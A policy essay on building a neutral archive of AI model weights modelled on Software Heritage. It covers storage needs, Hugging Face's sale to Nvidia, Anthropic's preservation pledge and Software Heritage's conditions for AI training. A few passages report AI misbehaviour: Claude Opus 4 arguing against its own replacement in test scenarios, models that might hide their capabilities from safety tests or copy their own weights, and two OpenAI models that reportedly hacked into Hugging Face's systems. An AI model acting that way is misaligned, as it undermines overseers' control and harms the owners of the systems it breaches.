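# Software Heritage as a template for a neutral archive of AI models

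## What Software Heritage is and what an AI model archive would hold

Software Heritage is a non-profit archive with the largest collection of public source code ever built. Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, launched it in 2016, and UNESCO joined as a partner the following year. The archive copies code from wherever developers publish it, keeps the history of changes as well as the latest version, and lets anyone browse and download its contents.

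Software Heritage is a natural starting point for anyone who wants to archive trained AI models under a neutral custodian, meaning one that neither competes with the companies that hand over their models nor answers to any one company or government. Over ten years, the people behind it have had to find a legal host, raise money, gather material from hundreds of millions of addresses and keep it intact. They designed the archive for source code, though, and the differences between source code and trained models determine how much of that design can be reused.

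### From idea to public archive

The idea dates from 2014, when the computer scientists Roberto Di Cosmo and Stefano Zacchiroli became worried that nobody was looking after the history of public code. The first conversations took place that spring at IRILL, a free-software research centre in Paris, as Di Cosmo recalled in Software Heritage's *We have come a long way, and the road ahead* (2016). Months of preparation followed, much of it spent looking for a host. On 21 October 2014 Inria's director, Antoine Petit, encouraged Di Cosmo to propose the project to the institute's decision-making bodies. They approved it in March 2015, and a very small team began collecting code that summer.

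The founders of Software Heritage started just in time to copy two popular code-hosting sites, Gitorious and Google Code, which announced in 2015 that they would close. More than 1.5 million projects had to find a new home, according to *Software Heritage* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2017). The founders concluded that companies that host code may preserve it for a while as a side effect of their business, but shouldn't be relied on to do so in the long run. A single developer can also remove code that many others need. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu took down 11 lines of JavaScript on which millions of software packages depended, directly or indirectly, according to Undark's *A Wayback Machine for Source Code*.

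Inria unveiled the project on 30 June 2016. By then it had collected more than 20 million software projects and 2.5 billion distinct files, by the count it gave the press (Software Heritage, 2016). Inria and UNESCO signed their agreement on 3 April 2017, but the public could not browse the collection until a ceremony at UNESCO on 7 June 2018. *Four billion software files are open to all* (Aragon, 2018) reported that the archive then held more than four billion files from over 80 million origins, an origin being an address from which the archive copied a project. Di Cosmo guessed that year that it held about a quarter of the world's open-source software. The team had therefore collected for almost three years before opening the archive to the public, which made sense when the material was disappearing.

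Software Heritage's tenth-anniversary event took place at UNESCO on 28 January 2026. UNESCO announced there that it was renewing the partnership with a five-year programme on digital public goods (Software Heritage, *Takeaways*, 2026). The Inria Foundation hosts the archive, which does not yet have its own independent organisation.

By October 2026 the archive held about 30 billion source files from 445 million origins, along with 6 billion commits, or recorded changes to a project, according to *Software Heritage Identifiers* (Nesbitt, 2026). It stores each file only once, even if many projects contain it, which helps keep the archive to about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) after compression (Zacchiroli, 2026). About 20 people run it.

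Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025* gives two different file counts. Di Cosmo's opening letter says the archive holds more than 56 billion files, while the data page a few pages later gives just over 27 billion for December 2025. The lower number fits the other figures. The organisation's own summary of the report repeats it, and in March Software Heritage (2026) counted 28 billion. The data page also says the archive takes in 85 files a second, or about 2.7 billion a year, which would bring it from 27 billion in December to a little over 29 billion by October.

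### Model weights, and who holds them

An AI model is only partly an ordinary program. Its developers write a fairly short piece of code that lays out a network of calculations, then train the network on a very large amount of data. Training sets the numbers in the network, which are called weights or parameters. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the numbers that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how much importance it gives to different aspects of its input. A working model needs both the weights and the code that runs them, because the code alone produces noise. An archive of models would therefore hold some very large files of numbers, plus a modest amount of software and documentation.

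An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Open weights can still come with conditions. Moonshot AI allows most commercial use of K3 but sets extra terms for large businesses that offer it as a service. With a closed-weight model, such as the Claude models of the American company Anthropic, only the developer and its contractors hold the weights, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers back.

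Open-weight models, which anyone can download, made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025, according to the OECD publication *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. But the most capable models are closed, so an archive that took only downloadable models would hold most foundation models without the leading ones.

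A retired model is one that its developer no longer offers to users. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's withdrawals, defines a retired model as one to which requests fail. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired eight models between January and November 2026. The latest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, retired on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in its full name. Anthropic retires models because keeping old ones in service is costly and complex, as it explained in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

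When a developer retires a closed model, it stops offering the service but can keep the weights, as Anthropic has promised to do. Outsiders still lose access as completely as if the weights had been deleted, because they never had a copy. If the model is open-weight, copies that people have already downloaded keep working after the developer shuts down its own service.

### How much space models take

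Developers often train models in a format called BF16, which uses two bytes per weight. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes in this format. The 2 petabytes that Software Heritage needs for 30 billion source files would hold about 1,000 models of that size.

The largest open-weight models of 2026 have on the order of a trillion weights. Mistral AI reports 1.05 trillion for its newest large model in *Mistral Large 4*. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion, which would take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The files Moonshot AI released take up only about 1.4 terabytes, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, an estimate by the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 (2026) of what it costs to run the model. That is about half a byte per weight, so the released files store the weights far less precisely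 than BF16 does.

| Model and format | Weights | Bytes per weight | Size | Number that fit in 2 petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round example, 16-bit | 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 1,000 |
| Mistral Large 4, 8-bit | 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1.1 TB | about 1,800 |
| Kimi K3, 16-bit | 2.78 trillion | 2 | 5.56 TB | about 360 |
| Kimi K3, as released | 2.78 trillion | about 0.5 | 1.4 TB | about 1,400 |

Rounding can go much further. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes tools for running models on small machines, offers a version of 223 gigabytes instead of 1.1 terabytes. The company reports that this version keeps 91% of the original's accuracy. That is good enough for most users, but an archive has reason to ask for the most precise version that exists, because rounding can't be undone and anyone can make a smaller copy later.

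Storage looks like a minor obstacle to archiving frontier models. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but if each of the eight models it retired in 2026 had a trillion weights at two bytes per weight, together they would fill 16 terabytes, less than 1% of what Software Heritage already stores. The total would grow with backup copies and with the many smaller models and modified versions in circulation. It would grow a good deal more if the archive also kept intermediate training data, which runs to tens of terabytes for a model like K3.

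The number of objects is the more telling comparison, because a model archive would hold far fewer. An average file in Software Heritage takes up less than 70 kilobytes after compression, so a single trillion-weight model takes up about as much space as 30 million of them. Software Heritage has had to automate nearly everything because twenty people cannot look at 30 billion files one by one, but the same twenty could discuss a thousand models with the companies that made them.

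### Where weights differ from code

Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli based their case for the archive on the fact that people can read source code. They contrasted it with executable binaries, the machine-ready form of a program, which people often can't understand. Model weights are like binaries in this respect. 快刀青衣 explains that someone who opens K3's files with the proper tools sees only layers of enormous number tables. Specialists can learn something from studying those numbers, but nobody reads them line by line as a programmer reads code.

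Model weights resemble binaries, but an archive has to preserve them for their own sake. The owner of a lost binary can usually rebuild it from the source code, but weights have no readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training data together with the training code, and even a developer that had kept both would have to pay for the whole training run again and would probably get different weights. Weights are also the form in which people change a model, typically by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

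Code also tends to come with its history. Because much software is developed in the open, Software Heritage can record how a project grew from its earliest days, including the notes in which programmers explain their changes. A model is usually published only once it is finished, and its name may not identify a single set of weights. Mistral AI put Mistral Large 4 on public preview on 6 October 2026. It released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's scores, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The model that people tried in early October was presumably slightly different from the one they could download at the end of the month.

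People can read source code without running it, but model weights are of little use until somebody runs them. Martindale (2026) noted in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that K3 needs serious hardware to serve at scale. According to 快刀青衣, it takes at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips on which large models run), costing more than 17 million yuan (well over two million US dollars) and drawing close to 45 kilowatts. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks at each step, but all 896 must stay in fast memory because any of them may be needed at the next step. The model's 1.4 terabytes would fit on one ordinary hard disk, so storing it is far cheaper than running it. A heavily compressed version, such as Unsloth's, fits on a desktop machine but is no longer exactly the model that the developer released.

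The largest difference is secrecy. Nearly everything in Software Heritage is there because somebody chose to publish it, so a thief who copied the whole archive would gain almost nothing. The weights of a closed frontier model are often among its developer's most valuable trade secrets, and a competitor who obtained the file would have the product itself. Theft would also put other people at risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can recall weights after their release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning. They were writing about deliberate releases, but the same would be true of stolen weights, and nobody would have assessed the risks first.

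How much a thief would gain from stealing a closed model depends on how far it is ahead of open-weight models. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. For skills useful in cyberattack and defence, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A custodian might therefore not have to guard a given model for ever. Even so, developers are unlikely to hand over their current best models, and an old model can still do harm if its safeguards are removed.

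Each feature of Software Heritage's design needs to be checked separately for model weights that anyone can download and for weights that a developer keeps secret. For example, Software Heritage gathers most of its code with software that visits public sites and copies what it finds. That could work for Kimi K3, whose weights are public, but an archive would have to ask Anthropic for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because there is no public copy.

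## Checking the need: who keeps model weights today

A new archive of AI models is worth building only if the organisations that already hold the weights leave some need unmet. Developers hold the weights of their closed models, and open-weight models are usually held by Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data for anyone to use. In 2026 a new Swiss foundation linked to the Internet Archive, the American non-profit best known for saving old web pages, announced that it would archive models too. All of these holders have made some promises, but it is much less clear who could enforce them and what would end them.

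### What developers promise

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all the models it releases publicly, and of any model it uses significantly within the company from then on. Including internal models is useful because outsiders may never hear of them. The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

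Anthropic keeps a report with each set of weights. Staff interview a model when they withdraw it, record its answers and note any preferences it expresses about future models, though the company doesn't commit to acting on them. A trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced mostly neutral answers about retirement, and requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a guide for users who have to switch models.

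Anthropic promised less than an archivist would want. It committed to keeping only the weights and the report, not the code that runs the model, though it presumably keeps the code too, since it wants to be able to offer old models again. It did not say how many copies it has or where they are, and it offered outsiders no proof that the files are intact.

Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping old models. Some users prefer them, and researchers can still learn a lot from them. The company also thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative reason. Its other reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when the testers left it no ethical way to object, it behaved in ways that worried Anthropic. The company hopes models will behave better if they are not deleted when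 they are retired.

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of these reasons but calls the safety one misguided. He argues that if people have to choose policies to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed it. The pledge doesn't depend on the safety reason, because the research reason alone justifies keeping a file that costs so little to store.

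Anthropic made its promise to the public at large, in a post on its website, and named nobody who could enforce it. Later management could withdraw it in another post. Even if the company keeps its word, the promise will lapse if the company closes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the pledge but objected that it makes the models' survival depend on Anthropic's. He thought the company could practically arrange for others to take over the weights if it ceased to exist, and to hold them until somebody could release them safely. He didn't say who should do this, but a neutral custodian could fill the role.

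It's also unclear what would count as the end of the company. If a larger firm bought Anthropic and absorbed it, the new owner could argue that Anthropic's lifetime was over. In a bankruptcy, the weights would be among the most valuable assets, and a buyer who wanted the newest models might not keep the oldest.

When Anthropic published its pledge, Mowshowitz wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. He also assumed that Anthropic had been keeping its weights all along. Other developers may well keep theirs without promising to, because weights cost a great deal to produce and very little to store.

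OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly brought it back as a "legacy model" after an outcry, as Häggström recalls. It could do this because it still had the weights. Häggström finds the commercial argument understandable, although he thinks the users' attachment was misguided. A less popular model would probably have stayed offline, and the preservation of its weights would then have depended on a company that had no customers asking for them.

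Anyone planning an archive should therefore ask every developer which models it still has, whether it has the code to run them, how long it will keep them, and who gets them if it closes. Anthropic has said publicly how long it will keep its models, but it has not named a successor.

### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026). It hosts open weights as Google Code and Gitorious hosted source code before they closed. It keeps models because hosting them is its business, and the founders of Software Heritage decided that this was not a safe basis for long-term preservation.

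Hugging Face is also about to change owners. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that large models run on, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculated that this is about 86 times what Hugging Face earns in a year, and concluded that Nvidia was paying more for the company's position at the centre of open-source AI than for its present business. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders, and Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion to persuade employees to stay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The sale was still waiting for regulators' approval on 4 December, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

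Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The three founders are staying on, and one of them, Clément Delangue, said they wanted to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, argued that the company has its own reasons to keep Huang's promise, because the platform can only grow if developers trust it and can run their models wherever they like (Fierce Network, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*).

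Boitano has a point, since a platform that drove away users of other chips would lose much of what Nvidia is paying for. But Nvidia could favour its own products without driving anyone away. Hugging Face runs Transformers, a software library that Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, calls the gatekeeper for model releases. He says in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) that the library already leans towards Nvidia because Nvidia's chips are so popular. He expects Nvidia's ownership to give the people who run the library a reason to disfavour Nvidia's competitors, even without a conspiracy.

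After the sale, Hugging Face would not be a neutral custodian, because its owner, Nvidia, competes with other developers. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models on the site and calls itself the largest contributor. It is also in talks to take over or invest more in Reflection AI, another maker of open models, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

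The founders of Hugging Face apparently worried about this too. The Financial Times reported that they turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to stay independent. Delangue has not confirmed the offer. If the report is right, the founders went from refusing a minority stake to selling the whole company in about a year. An archive that has to last for decades needs more than its current owners' wish to stay independent.

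Regulators might turn some of Nvidia's promises into binding conditions. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, Stan wrote, citing Reuters. European regulators are also looking at the openness pledge, and ten civil society organisations have urged them to investigate, according to Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*. But European regulators may not be able to do much. The EU normally reviews a purchase only if at least two of the companies involved each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's total revenue is only about $150 million a year. Nvidia has gone to court over the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai, which also fell short of the threshold. The European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026.

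Even binding conditions of this kind would do little for preservation. Huang's promises cover which models and chips people may use, not how long Hugging Face will keep a model that hardly anyone downloads. Developers can also take down models they have uploaded, much as Azer Koçulu took down his 11 lines of JavaScript. This weakness predates the sale, but a new owner may look harder at the cost of storing 3 million models, most of which are probably seldom used.

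A popular open-weight model would survive the loss of Hugging Face, because thousands of people and companies have their own copies. Obscure models are at risk, including early versions and the many variants that small teams make by fine-tuning. They matter to anyone who wants to trace how a later model came about. Even if a private copy survives, a researcher who gets it from a stranger twenty years from now will want to know whether it is the file that the developer released.

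A second copy held by another organization would also help with security. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its AI models had hacked into Hugging Face's data processing systems without permission, as Taha reported. An intruder could delete or quietly alter open weights, even though nobody needs to steal them. The organization with the independent copy could notice the change and restore the original.

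### Internet Archive Switzerland

Internet Archive Switzerland comes closest to a neutral custodian among existing organisations. It is an independent non-profit foundation under Swiss law, based in St. Gallen, and held its launch there on 5 May 2026, according to *Launch of Internet Archive Switzerland* (2026), a notice from Lenz & Staehelin, the law firm that helped to set it up. It belongs to a group of organisations that share the aims of the Internet Archive in San Francisco, but is legally separate from it. The Internet Archive has thirty years of experience and holds a million software programs as well as saved web pages.

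The foundation's plans for AI models centre on the Gen AI Archive, a joint project with the School of Computer Science at the University of St. Gallen under Professor Damian Borth. According to heise online's *Humanity's Memory*, the project is meant to preserve both models and their output so that people can later understand how algorithms shaped society. Models change too quickly for traditional archives to document them.

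At the launch this was still a plan. According to the foundation's launch announcement, *Internet Archive Switzerland* (2026), the partners "aim to begin archiving AI models". The foundation has also set out to rescue endangered archives from around the world, so models are only part of its work.

Anyone who wants to set up a similar archive should talk to Borth's group first. The group can download open weights without asking developers for them, so it could build a sizeable collection fairly quickly. But a non-profit foundation has no special power to make developers hand over closed weights. Anyone planning an archive should also ask what the group has collected so far, which models it plans to take and whether any developer has agreed to deposit a closed one. If the answers are good, a new archive might do better to hold a second copy of the Swiss collection than to start its own.

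### Why researchers want copies outside the developer

Researchers need old models to measure how fast AI is improving, and Häggström considers this a fairly uncontroversial reason for keeping them. Old test results are not always enough, because tests become less useful as models get better at them. Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 on a new test requires running both. Once a developer retires a closed model, only that developer can run it, and it has an interest in how the comparison turns out.

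The same problem affects replication, the practice of repeating a study to see whether its results hold up. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about fourteen months, and a careful study can take longer than that from first experiment to publication. By the time other scientists read the study, they may be unable to check its results.

Anthropic's interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 is a small example. Several people Mowshowitz quoted did not believe that the model's neutral answers about retirement were typical. One of them, Thebes, said that recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's employees and proposed using trusted outside interviewers. Another reported that the model had reacted with pain and fear when told it would be retired. Mowshowitz was reluctant to treat either version as the real one and wanted to combine the company's interviews with a wide variety of other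 people's conversations. This is reasonable, but it works only while outsiders can still run the model. Once Anthropic had retired Sonnet 3.6, they had only the conversations they had saved.

Investigations of past harm give a stronger reason to keep weights outside the company that developed the model. Suppose a family claims that a chatbot gave a relative dangerous advice two years ago. To find out how the chatbot tended to answer such questions, an investigator would need the version in service at the time, and the company under investigation would have the only copy. Even if the company were honest, everyone else would have to take its word that it had produced the right file. A custodian that had received the weights when the model came out could check the file against its own copy.

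Häggström notes that since GPT-4 in 2023, users have kept discovering new capabilities for months after a model's release. He has also argued that developers' own safety tests are unreliable, in part because a capable model might hide what it can do. If he is right, researchers will think of some of the most important questions about today's models only after developers have retired those models.

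People can find these arguments convincing without believing that models have feelings. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted, the programmer Simon Willison dismissed Anthropic's concern for the welfare of its models as "bizarre science fiction" but was completely in favour of archiving weights.

### Why the developer's own copy might be enough

The case against an outside archive rests on weights being easy to store but expensive to run. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in line with their number. Mowshowitz explains that engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and that the company must either leave expensive chips idle between requests or start the model up each time, which is slow. An archive with a locked copy of the weights and no chips could not be used to answer any of the researchers' questions.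 The developer already has the chips, the code and the people who know how the model works. If the aim is research, pressing developers to let researchers use retired models may be more useful than asking for the files.

Developers also have good commercial reasons to look after their weights. When a model comes out, its developer could give an outside body a short fingerprint computed from the weights file. The fingerprint would later show whether a file the developer presented was the same one, and the weights would never have to leave the developer's premises.

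The most serious objection is that some models should be deleted. Häggström imagines that, some time after Anthropic deploys a new model, somebody discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would need to shut it down at once. He thinks that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could copy them elsewhere. He considers such a situation plausible, so he concludes that Anthropic should not have made its pledge.

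Häggström was writing about a developer that keeps its own weights, but his argument applies even more strongly to a second copy held elsewhere. The weights could then be stolen from either place, and a developer that wanted to destroy a model would need the archive to cooperate. One reader of his article suggested, as a compromise, that safety researchers study the dangerous model for a limited time in a high-security facility with no network connection, then permanently delete it.

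The danger that Häggström describes is greatest for a new model that is more capable than all others, and it shrinks as other developers publish the weights of equally capable models. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so by the time Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, anyone could probably download something about as capable. A thief would have gained little from the older model's weights. This won't be true of every retired model, since one might have an unusual ability that nobody has noticed. An archive would also have to agree with the developer beforehand on who can order a deletion. Still, the lower risk is a good reason for an archive to ask for retired models rather than current ones.

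The other objections are sound as long as the developer stays in business, keeps its promises and is not under suspicion. A fingerprint can show that a file is genuine only if someone still has a copy. If a company fails, researchers also lose access to its engineers and chips.

### What a neutral archive could add

Nobody has made a lasting promise to keep the full range of published open-weight models, although the Gen AI Archive may come to do so. An archive could easily start by copying the files from Hugging Face while they are still there, ideally before the sale to Nvidia goes through. The famous models are unlikely to be lost, so an archive would add most by keeping the less popular ones and recording exactly which file each developer released.

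For closed weights, the gap is harder to fill and probably more important. The simplest solution would be for developers to publish the weights of models they retire, and some people demanded this when Anthropic announced its pledge. Mowshowitz thought the demand unreasonable because publishing the weights would reveal so many trade secrets. He also quoted a commentator known as Janus, who agreed about the secrets and suggested that a developer unwilling to keep running its old models could have a trusted third party do so.

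A more modest option is for a neutral archive to hold a copy that nobody may use while the developer exists and honours its own pledge. Anthropic would give up very little by agreeing to this for the eight models it retired in 2026, since it already intends to keep them and its customers can no longer use them. The deposit would still be valuable because the models would outlast the company, as Mowshowitz wanted. In the meantime, researchers would still have to negotiate access with Anthropic.

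## Writing the mandate: what to collect and on what principles

A neutral archive of AI models needs a written mandate that states what it collects, why, and what it will never do with the collection. Software Heritage's mandate is to collect, preserve and share all publicly available source code. Its founders settled their principles before AI developers took an interest in the archive. Once developers became interested, Software Heritage had to decide how much control it wanted over the use of its collection, and it then learned how much control it had in practice.

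### The founding principles

In their 2017 paper, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli gave a reason for each principle. The most ambitious principle was not to select projects in advance. They thought the archive could take every public project because source code is small and much of it is duplicated. They also thought nobody can tell early on which projects will matter. When Rasmus Lerdorf released PHP in 1995 as a set of tools for personal home pages, hardly anyone would have guessed that it would become the most popular language for programming websites, so an archive that waited for it to become important would have missed its beginnings.

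To be able to take every project, Software Heritage keeps only the source code and the history of changes, and leaves the rest to others. The founders would ideally also have saved project websites, mailing lists, bug reports and even the machines that ran the software. Doing this for millions of projects would have cost far too much, and other archives were already saving some of that material.

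The archive runs only on free software, which anyone may inspect, change and reuse. The founders argued that people can preserve information for the long term only if they know exactly how the archive's tools work. Publishing the tools also makes it easier for other institutions to run a copy of the archive. The founders wanted many copies because they assumed that things would go wrong, through technical failure or a legal or economic decision. They planned a network of mirrors (full copies run by separate institutions) in different countries and on different kinds of storage.

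Since the founders did not trust companies with long-term preservation, they wanted a non-profit foundation. Civil society, industry and governments would all support it, so that it could survive losing any one of them. The archive therefore had to be useful to all three. Preservation is expensive, and it is easier to pay for if many people need the archive for other reasons.

A less famous principle would suit a model archive particularly well. Software Heritage aims to record only facts whose origin it can state. For example, it records that a certain version of a certain program identified a file as C++, rather than just that the file is written in C++. A model archive could likewise record that Mistral AI uploaded a particular file on 29 October 2026 and called it Mistral Large 4. The record would still be true if someone later found that the company had uploaded the wrong file.

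### What "non-commercial" means in practice

In its 2025 activity report, Software Heritage offers libraries "a stable, non-commercial Archive", but it also works closely with business. Microsoft, Huawei, Nokia and Intel were among its early sponsors. It has hired Bastien Guerry, formerly the French government's chief free software officer, to develop partnerships and services for industry and public administration. Its swh-scanner tool compares a company's code with the archive and shows which parts came from elsewhere. The organisation also helps companies prepare for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

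The word "non-commercial" therefore describes the operator, which has no shareholders and does not run the collection for profit. The word does not limit what others may do with the contents. A company can sell a product that includes an archived program if the program's licence allows it, as free-software licences do. Software Heritage doesn't check for a licence before it copies code, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so users have to find out for themselves what they may do with it.

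Software Heritage is recognized as a public good even though companies use its archive commercially. On 16 January 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology that serves the public, gave the archive a certificate valid for one year (Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Software Heritage Archive* (2026)). In its registry entry, Software Heritage lists as a benefit that many companies train AI models on its datasets.

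A model archive might qualify too, because the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* covers AI systems and collections of content as well as software and data. Reviewers look for open licensing, among other things. An archive could probably meet this requirement for many of its open-weight models but not for closed models it stores without releasing, so it might have to apply for the open collection alone.

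### How AI developers tested the mandate

In 2023 researchers asked whether they could build AI models from the archive, and the team had to decide whether to say yes. Di Cosmo recalled in Software Heritage's *Navigating the challenges of artificial intelligence* (2025) that long discussions followed. The result was a statement on language models for code, which Software Heritage (2023) published on 19 October. The organisation argued that developers were already building such models and would not stop, so what mattered was how they did it and who benefited. It set three conditions for training on the archive:

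- **Open models.** Developers must release the resulting model under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use it. Knowledge from the archive must not be "monopolized for private gain".
- **Identified training data.** Developers must state exactly which files they took from the archive, for example by publishing their SWHIDs (Software Hash Identifiers, which anyone can compute from the files themselves).
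- **Opt-out.** Authors should have a way, where possible, to exclude their code before training begins.

Software Heritage's demand that models be open goes well beyond non-profit status, since it governs what users may do with what they learn from the collection. Software Heritage attached no penalty to the demand and promised only to "consider collaborating" with organisations that commit to the conditions.

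BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, was the first to do so. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how it built a dataset, The Stack v2, mostly from Software Heritage's copies of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. BigCode used the dataset to train StarCoder2, a family of models with up to 15 billion weights, then released the weights and published the SWHIDs of the code. It announced the training run on X and gave developers until 20 November 2023, a month after Software Heritage's statement, to opt out. It then removed 22,066 files out of more than 600 million. The removed files belonged to 91 users and organisations. Many developers had probably never heard of the deadline, though perhaps few minded their code being used.

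In *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024), Software Heritage called StarCoder2 "fully aligned with our principles". Ian Eure, a programmer who contributes to the free-software project Guix, disagreed within three weeks. In *Concerns/questions around Software Heritage Archive* (2024), he complained that BigCode had trained on code without a clear licence and that a public demonstration of a StarCoder2 chatbot produced code without naming its source. He also wrote that opt-out requests had waited for nearly a year and that Hugging Face had honoured only one. He can't have been counting every request, since BigCode had removed the code of 91 users and organisations before training. A month later, Eure reported that Hugging Face had begun to work through the backlog but left the code in older versions.

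Simon Tournier (2024), another participant in the discussion, replied that people who release free software can't forbid uses they dislike. Eure answered that he wanted his code out of the models to keep it free. He had released it under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code on the same terms. If a model reproduces GPL code without its licence, the next user won't know about this requirement.

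BigCode said it had excluded code under the GPL and similar licences, but Eure found his own GPL code in the training set. Courtès (2024), in *Next Steps For the Software Heritage Problem*, looked for two large GPL projects and found neither. Both men may well have been right. BigCode searched for licences in files with names such as LICENSE or README, while Eure had put his notices at the top of each source file. BigCode's software therefore probably classified his code as unlicensed, a category BigCode had decided to include.

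Better software would not have solved every problem. BigCode had already acknowledged in *StarCoder* (2023), its paper on the previous model, that an opt-out covers only the copy of a project that the author names, so code that somebody else has copied into another project stays in the dataset. Software Heritage tells developers that the only sure way to keep code out of language models is not to make it public.

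BigCode could reasonably say that it had met the conditions. Software Heritage had asked for the training data to be identified, but not for it to be licensed, and had asked for an opt-out only "where possible". But the opt-out was meant to protect authors, who had no part in the arrangement and could not enforce it. A better rule would have included somebody to check compliance, a deadline for answering requests and a consequence for missing it.

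### CodeCommons and The Stack v3

Di Cosmo (2025) wrote of StarCoder2, in *From Software Heritage to Code Commons*, that building a model this way is possible but hard to do well. He listed the difficulty of finding out who really owns a source file and the cost of detecting licences on such a scale.

Software Heritage responded with CodeCommons, a two-year project funded by the French government that began in January 2025. According to Software Heritage's *CodeCommons* (2025), the partners plan to scan tens of billions of files for licences and link code to its authors and to discussions about it. AI developers could then request, for example, all Python code under certain licences with no known security flaws, instead of each downloading and cleaning the same material. Software Heritage (2025) also announced a group for AI developers who commit to responsible use of the archive.

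With CodeCommons, Software Heritage is trying to make the responsible option the easiest one, which is sensible for an organisation that can't force anyone to take it. In May 2026 Di Cosmo, the archive's director, told a meeting of AI developers in Paris that they were all using The Stack v2. He then asked in his slides, *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026), who was respecting the principles and who was contributing back, which suggests that he had no way to check.

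Software Heritage supplied the code for the dataset behind StarCoder2, but Hugging Face, its partner on that project, copied the code for the next version directly from GitHub. *The Stack v3* (2026) contains code from 224 million projects, collected in a crawl that ended on 7 August 2025. It identifies files by an ordinary fingerprint instead of a SWHID. Hugging Face chose which projects to copy by combining a public record of GitHub activity with Software Heritage's list of GitHub addresses from May 2025.

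Hugging Face probably did this for convenience, not to escape the conditions. It still lets developers opt out, and it records which version of each project it copied. The Stack v2 contained only identifiers, so users had to fetch the files from a separate archive, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The new version includes the files and is about two years more up to date.

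The condition about open models no longer applies. Hugging Face's licence for The Stack v3 allows commercial use with credit, though users must also respect the licences of the original projects. A company could train a model on the dataset and keep the weights private without breaking any promise to Software Heritage.

### What an archive can enforce

Defending Software Heritage against its critics in 2024, Courtès wrote that anyone can use the archive for any purpose, and that Hugging Face "didn't have to" follow the principles because it could have scraped the code from elsewhere. According to Software Heritage's *Terms of use for bulk access*, bulk access is not meant for copying the archive for use elsewhere. Software Heritage can refuse to work with a company and can slow down large downloads, but neither measure does much to stop a company that can get the same code from GitHub.

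An archive of open-weight models would be in the same position. If it allowed only non-profit research on its copy of Kimi K3, companies would download the model from another site. The archive would have more power over a model that had disappeared everywhere else, but restricting that model would defeat the purpose of saving it. The archive would do better to pass on the developer's licence and add no conditions.

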